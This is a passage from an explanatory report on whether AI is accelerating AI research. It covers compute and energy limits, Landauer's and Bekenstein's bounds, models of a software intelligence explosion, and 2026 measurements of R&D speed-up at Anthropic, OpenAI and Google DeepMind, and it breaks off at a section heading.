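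Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come only from experiment compute. When growth is steady, this gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

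Here γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, and r is the returns to research. Compute lengthens the time horizon both by training larger models and by running the experiments that improve algorithms. If γ and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check whether the elasticity γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. A single elasticity, estimated at 0.45, fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute (R² was 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how compute was divided between model size and data). At that value, ten times the compute gives a time horizon about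 2.8 times as long. The curve flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

In OpenAI's own projection of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. Applying the rule to that projection moves the date when AI can do tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, AI reaches this milestone seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves, the remaining time to each milestone doubles, so one that was five years away arrives five years late. Allowing for the flattening lengthens the delays further, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

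The model assumes that research labour does not constrain progress, which excludes the software loop. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, since halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems doing research could change it much more if their labour can replace experiments, because algorithms might then improve quickly even as compute growth slowed.

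The dates in the forecast already look too late. They extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability. That estimate is uncertain because the longest task in METR's test takes 30 hours. Roughly two more doublings would bring the horizon to a working month, so AI could reach this milestone before the projected slowdown begins. In that case, under the model, the slowdown would mainly delay progress on longer tasks and at the stricter standard of 80% reliability, where Todd put the horizon at only about six hours.

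## Energy and physical limits

Companies can buy chips faster than they can get the power plants and grid connections to run them. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), or about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world used, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, and AI-focused ones to use three times as much as in 2025.

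### Power as a present constraint

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware in November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to the sites' hardware figures at peak. The data center figures are capacities, so actual use may be lower, and a single training run may use only part of a site.

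The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, the record would reach about 3,600 MW by the spring of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have about 2,263 MW, which would mean the record doubles about every 16 months. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear by then.

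A data centre can be running within two to three years, but the wider energy system needs longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. GE Vernova, for example, has a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines and is taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). It thinks the high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026). Together, the two backlogs are more than three times the average power use of all the world's data centres, though many of the turbines will go to other customers.

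Some American developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site. This may not be much faster, because gas turbines are also scarce. To supply a data centre reliably, they also have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building.

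Local opposition now stops far more investment than the reports from early 2026 suggested. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of cancelled American projects by early October, about half of it in the third quarter. Relae, a climate company, has a lower count for that quarter, with 16 projects stopped by opposition, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) values those 16 projects at $64 billion.

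It is less clear that the losses are rising steadily. Data Center Watch, which counts delays as well as cancellations, found 75 affected projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter (*Q1 2026*). It counted 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). None of these figures measures lost compute, because a developer can build elsewhere and a project's value may cover many years of spending.

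### How power limits the growth of compute

The number of operations per second that a data centre can perform (C) is at most its power in watts (P) multiplied by the number of operations its chips perform per joule (η):

C = P × η

A watt is one joule per second, so the joules cancel. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rates:

growth rate of C = growth rate of P + growth rate of η

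Compute can therefore grow each year by at most the growth factor for power multiplied by the growth factor for energy efficiency, or by the sum of the two rates if they are continuous. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, a factor of 1.4. The table combines this estimate with several rates of growth in power.

| Case | Power, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Compute, growth per year |
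|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, trend since 2024 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Largest site, known plans to 2028 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI-focused data centres, IEA projection to 2030 | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

The first row agrees well with a separate measurement by Epoch AI, which finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

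Training compute for frontier language models has grown even faster, about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers can increase training compute faster than the largest site grows by giving a run more of the site, training for longer, connecting several sites or using less precise numbers, which take less energy to process. These methods can't make up the difference indefinitely.

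The last row of the table implies that global AI compute would grow about 16-fold in five years, compared with 98-fold if the computing power of chips sold kept growing at its current rate of 2.5-fold a year. Growth could exceed the IEA's projection, since companies could pay for faster construction. The agency also considers higher growth possible after 2030, once investment has relieved some of the bottlenecks.

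Better algorithms would partly offset a shortage of power. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 5.2-fold a year under the IEA's power projection, rather than the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues estimate. They suggest that effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would take three years at the tenfold rate and a little over four at the slower one. Scarce power would therefore delay progress from growing compute but not stop it, and the software loop needs no extra power.

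The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, far faster than better chips alone could achieve, which shows how much software can contribute to efficiency. Total consumption is still rising because more people use AI, and because reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

### Whether AI speeds up the supply of energy

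Energy becomes part of a feedback loop only if better AI leads to more energy. In the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, calls AI an "energy taker" that is also becoming an "energy maker". Most of the evidence for this is financial. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate purchase agreements for renewable power in 2025. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. These deals are part of the investment loop, and the conditional ones will supply no electricity until the reactors are built.

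A crude calculation indicates how strongly electricity supply responds to better AI. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 1.5-fold in 2025, while effective compute grew about tenfold. Even if better AI caused all the growth in electricity use, 1% more effective compute brought only about 0.18% more electricity (ln 1.5/ln 10). If each extra 1% of electricity then supported 1% more compute, the loop would contribute 0.18 towards the total of 1 needed for acceleration. Much of that is already part of the investment loop, so adding the two would double-count it. The long-run response could be stronger, because power plants ordered today will not appear in the figures for years.

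AI can also help more directly, for instance by getting more capacity out of existing power lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules (3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, and nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But much of the saving would be in fuel for factories, buildings and vehicles, which data centres can't use. AI could also raise energy demand by 1% to 4% by making the economy grow faster, which might cancel the saving.

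More importantly, a saving of 3% happens only once. For a loop to accelerate, each improvement in AI would have to raise the growth rate of the energy supply further. There is little sign of this yet. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to using AI is a lack of digital skills, and even a perfectly designed power plant needs permits, materials and construction.

### Landauer's limit

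Physics sets a minimum energy cost for some computing steps. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One gigawatt is 10^9 joules per second, enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures per second.

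Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the Nvidia H100 up to 1.4 × 10^12 arithmetic operations per second per watt, using 16-bit numbers. At best, then, each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. This is 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but an operation erases more than one bit.

A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit result turns 32 bits into 16, so it must erase about 16 bits. An ordinary circuit also discards many intermediate results, perhaps 1,000 bits in all.

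| | Energy per operation | Operations per second from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 7 × 10^−13 J | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased | 2.9 × 10^−18 J | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Landauer's limit, 16 bits erased | 4.6 × 10^−20 J | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The H100 is therefore between 250,000 and 16 million times above the limit. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would take 37 to 49 years to close that gap. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips are somewhat closer. Chips will probably reach practical limits sooner, because they also use energy to move data and to keep random heat from causing errors.

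Colder chips would not get around the limit. At 3 K, erasing a bit takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but an ideal refrigerator needs 99 times as much energy as the erasure to move the heat back to room temperature, so the total is the same. The chip's temperature likewise cancels out of the formula that Jafari and colleagues use for the power available after cooling, if the cooling is ideal.

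Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its original state. In principle, it can perform any calculation this way with no minimum energy per operation, but it needs extra steps and memory and runs slowly.

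In simple designs for reversible computing, the energy lost per operation is proportional to the circuit's speed. A hundred chips at a tenth of the normal speed perform ten times as many operations as one chip at full speed. Each operation takes a tenth of the energy, so the total power is the same. With fixed power, compute therefore grows with the square root of the number of chips. The main constraint would then be the supply of hardware rather than energy, although the machine would still use some energy to erase bits when correcting errors.

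Two other bounds apply to any kind of computer. Bremermann's limit caps the processing rate of one kilogram of matter at about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Bekenstein's bound caps the information in a sphere with a radius of one metre and a mass of one kilogram at about 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

### Why a power cap does not rule out blow-up

It is tempting to conclude that limited energy makes a singularity impossible. Jafari and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines, but it has an important condition. They assume that the speed of improvement obeys:

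dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the rate of processing that power, memory and communication links allow at time t, and Φ(I) is how much capability a unit of processing adds when capability is I. A power cap keeps φ(t) finite. The theorem then excludes blow-up if Φ also passes the Osgood test, which it does if Φ(I) rises no faster than in proportion to I.

Nothing about electricity guarantees this second condition. Suppose power is constant and Φ is proportional to the square of capability:

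dI/dt = 0.1 × I²

If capability starts at 1 and t is in years, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 100 after 9.9 years and becomes infinite after ten. A one-gigawatt data centre would use only about 88 TWh over those ten years. Its power draw stays constant, but when capability is 100, each joule increases capability by 10,000 times as much as at the start.

Such an increase in the value of a joule may be unrealistic, but that depends on the returns to research, which power measurements don't capture. According to the paper's section on ultimate physical bounds, the theorem applies there without further assumptions about control policies or the growth of resources, though it still requires the condition on Φ.

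The theorem does rule out runaways that depend on more hardware. In the earlier example with a total exponent of 1.05, algorithms contributed only 0.4. If limits on power and bandwidth eventually hold compute, data and energy constant, only that 0.4 remains, and capability can't become infinite. A cap on power could therefore stop the investment loop without stopping a strong enough software loop.

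### Finitely many states

A stronger argument against infinite capability needs no growth equation. By Bekenstein's bound, a system of limited size and energy can hold only a finite number of bits, H, so it has at most 2^H distinguishable states. Every AI program that could run on it, together with all its memory, corresponds to one of those states. If the capability scale gives each state a finite score, at least one state has the highest score, and self-improvement cannot exceed it. The equation with I² must therefore fail before the tenth year, even if it was accurate earlier.

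The system could escape this maximum by spreading to more matter. But it can't spread faster than light, so the volume it could reach grows at most with the cube of time. In the long run, this growth is slower than any exponential growth.

The argument convincingly rules out infinite capability, but it gives almost no information about how high the maximum is. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Bekenstein's bound on the information that one kilogram can hold within a radius of one metre is about 30 orders of magnitude higher. Nobody knows how much capability the extra memory could support, and the best possible program might be only slightly better than a human or far better.

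A ceiling also may not slow growth much until a system gets close to it. If the earlier p = 1.2 law, with its blow-up in year ten, held up to a ceiling at a million times the starting level, capability would reach that ceiling after 9.4 years. Reaching a ceiling at a trillion times the starting level would take only seven months longer. Growth would probably slow before the ceiling, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when the frictions that slow it will begin to matter for automated AI research.

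### How much room remains

On the calculation above, the energy efficiency of chips could improve by roughly five to seven orders of magnitude without reversible computing. Data centres use 55 GW on average, and the whole world uses about 3,300 GW of electricity, or 60 times as much. If chips became that efficient and data centres used all of today's electricity supply, physics would allow about seven to nine orders of magnitude more computing than now. The power supply could also grow further, since sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, some three million times the power that data centres use.

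At recent growth rates, electricity supply would constrain AI before Landauer's limit on chip efficiency did. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, power use must grow by 79% a year. If AI now uses a quarter of data centres' electricity, or about 120 TWh a year, it would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today in a little over nine years, several decades before chips reached Landauer's limit. Doubling or halving the starting figure changes the date by only about 14 months.

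The limit to software improvement is much harder to estimate, because there is no equivalent of Landauer's limit for the computation needed to learn a skill. One possible comparison is the human brain. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a common but very uncertain estimate, a person uses about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 100 times as many, which suggests that software could become at least 100 times more efficient at reaching human-level ability.

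If the brain performs only 10^13 operations per second, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and at 10^17 it disappears. The comparison also leaves out what evolution had already built into the brain, and current models know far more facts than any person. But there is no reason to think the brain is the most efficient learner possible, so software could improve by much more than the gap.

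## How far a temporary acceleration could go

A temporary acceleration would probably end long before it reached any physical limit, because the returns to research (r) fall as researchers use up the easy ideas.

### From acceleration to an S-shaped path

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with λ = 1, so that twice the research effort makes progress twice as fast. The returns to research, r, start at 2 and fall by 0.2 with each doubling of software efficiency. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

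| Efficiency | r | Months to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 512 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,024 | 0 | no further progress |

This path is S-shaped on a logarithmic chart. If r had stayed at 2, efficiency would have become infinite after 3.4 years. Because r falls, efficiency is below 100 at that date and reaches its maximum of 1,024 after six years. The acceleration ends at an efficiency of 32, when r reaches 1, but efficiency rises another 32-fold while growth slows.

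The size of the spurt depends heavily on how quickly r falls, which the historical averages cannot show. If r fell by 0.1 per doubling instead of 0.2, the maximum would be about a million instead of 1,024.

### Two ways for a spurt to stall

Cunningham and colleagues describe two reasons why an elasticity in the loop would fall. The first is that AI may speed up only one of two necessary parts of a process. If the compute costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency (A) depends on the efficiency of each part as follows:

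1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose each part takes 50 units of compute, and AI makes the second part 100 times as efficient. The total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only doubles. At the start, 1% more efficiency in the second part raised overall efficiency by 0.5%. Now it adds only 0.01%, so the feedback from this part has almost disappeared.

The overall acceleration can end long before progress on the AI-assisted part slows down. For example, suppose that part starts with 90% of the total cost, and each 1% gain in its efficiency directly speeds up its further improvement by 0.7%. Better AI adds up to 1% more, in proportion to the part's current share of the total cost. Overall efficiency stops accelerating once it has grown 3.5-fold. By then the AI-assisted part is 4.8 times as efficient as at the start, and its own improvement keeps accelerating until it is 21 times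 as efficient. A company that tracked only this part would notice the overall slowdown much too late.

A low ceiling can also limit an acceleration. For example, chip software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Even if the whole training run became twice as fast, the gain would equal only about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year, however quickly AI achieved it.

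Neither problem has to be permanent. AI may learn to improve the neglected part, or researchers may replace an algorithm that can't be improved any further with a different one. Progress could then come in several spurts.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an AI agent can reach only those below a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

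apples left = h × e^(−H−G) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. H measures the work that people have done and G the work that agents have done, each adjusted for how quickly that group finds apples.

Suppose people halve the number of remaining apples every year, and agents can reach only the lowest 40% of the tree. After one year of human work, half the apples are left. An agent then quickly picks all the apples it can reach, which leaves 30% of the original number. Running the agent again yields no more apples, and people still need a year to get from 30% to 15%. The agent has saved them about nine months of work, but it can do so only once. In most other models of automated research, better AI speeds up progress permanently.

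Cunningham and Shetty found examples of this pattern in early 2026. In a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, an optimiser that people invented, reduced the time by 21% in one step, while two improvements from AI systems each saved about 1%. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training 11% faster. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what an agent could add to a well-optimised program range from a week to a month of professional work.

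Agents have become able to do more since then. In the spring, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with about 600 left. He expected the next big advance in models to bring "a few more". OpenAI's batch of mathematical manuscripts later that year fits the idea that each new generation of models brings a jump, but the jump was far larger than he expected.

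To model AI research, Cunningham and Shetty add feedback, so that each harvest lets the next model reach higher. Progress sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the current model's reach. Suppose a new model reaches one metre higher and finds six apples there, each of which adds 20 centimetres to its successor's reach. The successor gains 1.2 metres, and the one after that gains 1.44 metres. If there are only four apples per metre, the gains shrink to 0.8 metres, then 0.64, and the total gain, including the first metre, never exceeds five metres.

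The model is a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many easy improvements remain. It also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments and the help that AI gives to human researchers. The main implication for estimates of r is that one number may not describe the state of research well enough, because two programs can be equally efficient even though one still has many easy improvements left and the other has none.

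### Simulating a software-driven spurt

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the size and speed of a temporary acceleration in AI progress. In the scenario, the acceleration starts when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

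The results depend mainly on three quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Data on computer vision, with several adjustments |
| Possible further gain in training efficiency | 10^6 to 10^16 times | 10^11 times | Comparison with human learning |

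In one survey, five researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress. Their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total came to 28 times. The economic model gives a speed-up of 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median to be cautious.

The range for r already accounts for fixed experiment compute. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit.

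To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10^28 operations to train, compared with roughly 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They add four to ten more because AI could learn from better data than people do and use better learning algorithms than the brain's.

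They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year was about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years was about 20%. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%.

A year of progress here means a growth in effective compute of about tenfold, the average annual pace of recent years. Three years of progress is therefore a 1,000-fold increase. Forethought assumes that software and compute each contributed half of this growth. If compute is fixed, three years of overall progress requires as much software progress as usually takes six years.

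Two variations of the simulation gave similar results for three years of progress. One included the time needed to train each new model. In the other, AI's contribution to research grew gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32% in this second version, which started with less advanced software, so Davidson and Houlden gave it a higher r and more room for improvement.

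Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites, expect a much smaller spurt. They doubt that it would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which Forethought counts as about one year of progress.

### A model based on research taste

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is less favourable to self-sustaining acceleration. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the model's three stages, AI takes over all coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help.

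The main driver of the last stage is *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. The loop accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In the median case it does not, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, while in Forethought's simulation progress accelerates in about 60% of cases.

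This difference comes mainly from how the two models convert better software into research. Davidson and Houlden treat every improvement as equivalent to adding researchers, which always helps. In the AI Futures Project's model, the supply of experiment compute limits the benefit of more coding labour. The loop then depends on how much better AI becomes at choosing experiments. The project estimates this improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other tasks.

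Progress could still be fast even if self-sustaining acceleration is less likely, because the AI Futures model also includes growing compute. With developer Eli Lifland's parameters, the 2025 version gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to far surpassing the best humans at almost every cognitive task within a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. These estimates are not directly comparable with Forethought's, which start from the automation of all AI research.

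In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the training run of the leading model, because software improvements often take effect only after training. This change made very fast growth less likely in its simulations. Lifland also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, after seeing results from a new test of research judgement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive if companies waited before using each new frontier model for their own research. A 60-day wait delays it by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

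### How much depends on guesswork

The most serious objection to Forethought's simulation is that its inputs are largely guesses. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic worried that readers would "mistake the formality of the presentation" for evidence. Another complaint was that, although the equations are simple, estimating their inputs is complicated.

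The median of 1.2 for r illustrates the problem. Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

1. They double it to 2.8, because better training methods also make models more capable.
2. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
3. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows.
4. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers can no longer develop methods for ever larger hardware.
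5. They lower it to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by the time AI does all the research.

The first adjustment is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The other four steps alone would give an r of about 0.6.

The 60% chance of acceleration also follows directly from the range chosen for r. The simulation draws r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. If the range were 0.3 to 2.7, with a median of 0.9, the chance would be 45%.

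Davidson and Houlden largely accept the criticism. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out", call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and put little faith in its specific numbers. They published a tool that lets readers enter their own values. They still defend the broader conclusion that, over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

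Applying their update rule to individual cases shows which guesses affect the result most. In the table, the other inputs stay at their medians, including 11 years' worth of possible progress before the limit.

| Initial speed-up | Starting r | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 times | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 times | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 32 times | 1.2 | 6.7 |

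If r starts at 0.9 instead of 1.2, progress slows from the beginning. Software at first doubles every 11 days, and after a year a doubling takes 34 days. Even so, the year brings 2.6 years of progress. With r starting at 1.2, the doubling time falls only to about 9 days before rising to 18 days by the end of the year. That year brings 4.4 years of progress, hardly more than the four years that a constant eightfold speed-up of software would bring. In the median case, most of the spurt comes from the sudden arrival of AI labour. Self-sustaining acceleration adds little, though it matters much more if r starts well above 1.

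The initial speed-up depends on how far labour can replace experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that the benefit of extra labour has no ceiling (ρ = 0). If the benefit were instead capped at about sixfold, as the figure for US manufacturing implies, even a full year at top speed would bring less than three years of progress, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

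## What measurements inside AI companies show

Every estimate of a growth spurt depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders can only guess at this, but AI companies know how much compute and staff time went into each model and how much their researchers use AI. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of this information, and Anthropic also let an outside group examine its data.

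### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

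The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The year to October 2026 therefore brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace. If the old pace was 15 points a year, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows about 80-fold.

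The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

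It is also uncertain how far this applies to less clearly specified work. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to detect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with METR's tests of public models.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including unreleased internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks these models also rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, though he accepts that this could fit the public models alone. The size of the acceleration surprised some experts, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

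METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If that is right, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace relative to the old one, and without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that this may change.

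### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, the figures that would be most useful for measuring the software loop. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this either. Much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation, even for those who saw it.

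METR has some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But Bot Mutiny notes that METR's criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

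Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy uses this factor of 2 as a threshold. The company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is the plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed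 an early warning threshold.

### Different reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. Even if they finished that 46% instantly, Amdahl's law implies the whole set would go only 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

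In September OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

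Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

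Google's two statements may be compatible. If ideas are becoming harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI could then produce a large part of the latest gains without causing any acceleration. The three companies also measure different things, so their reports do not show that Anthropic's research has sped up more than its competitors'.

### Better experiments, weaker ideas

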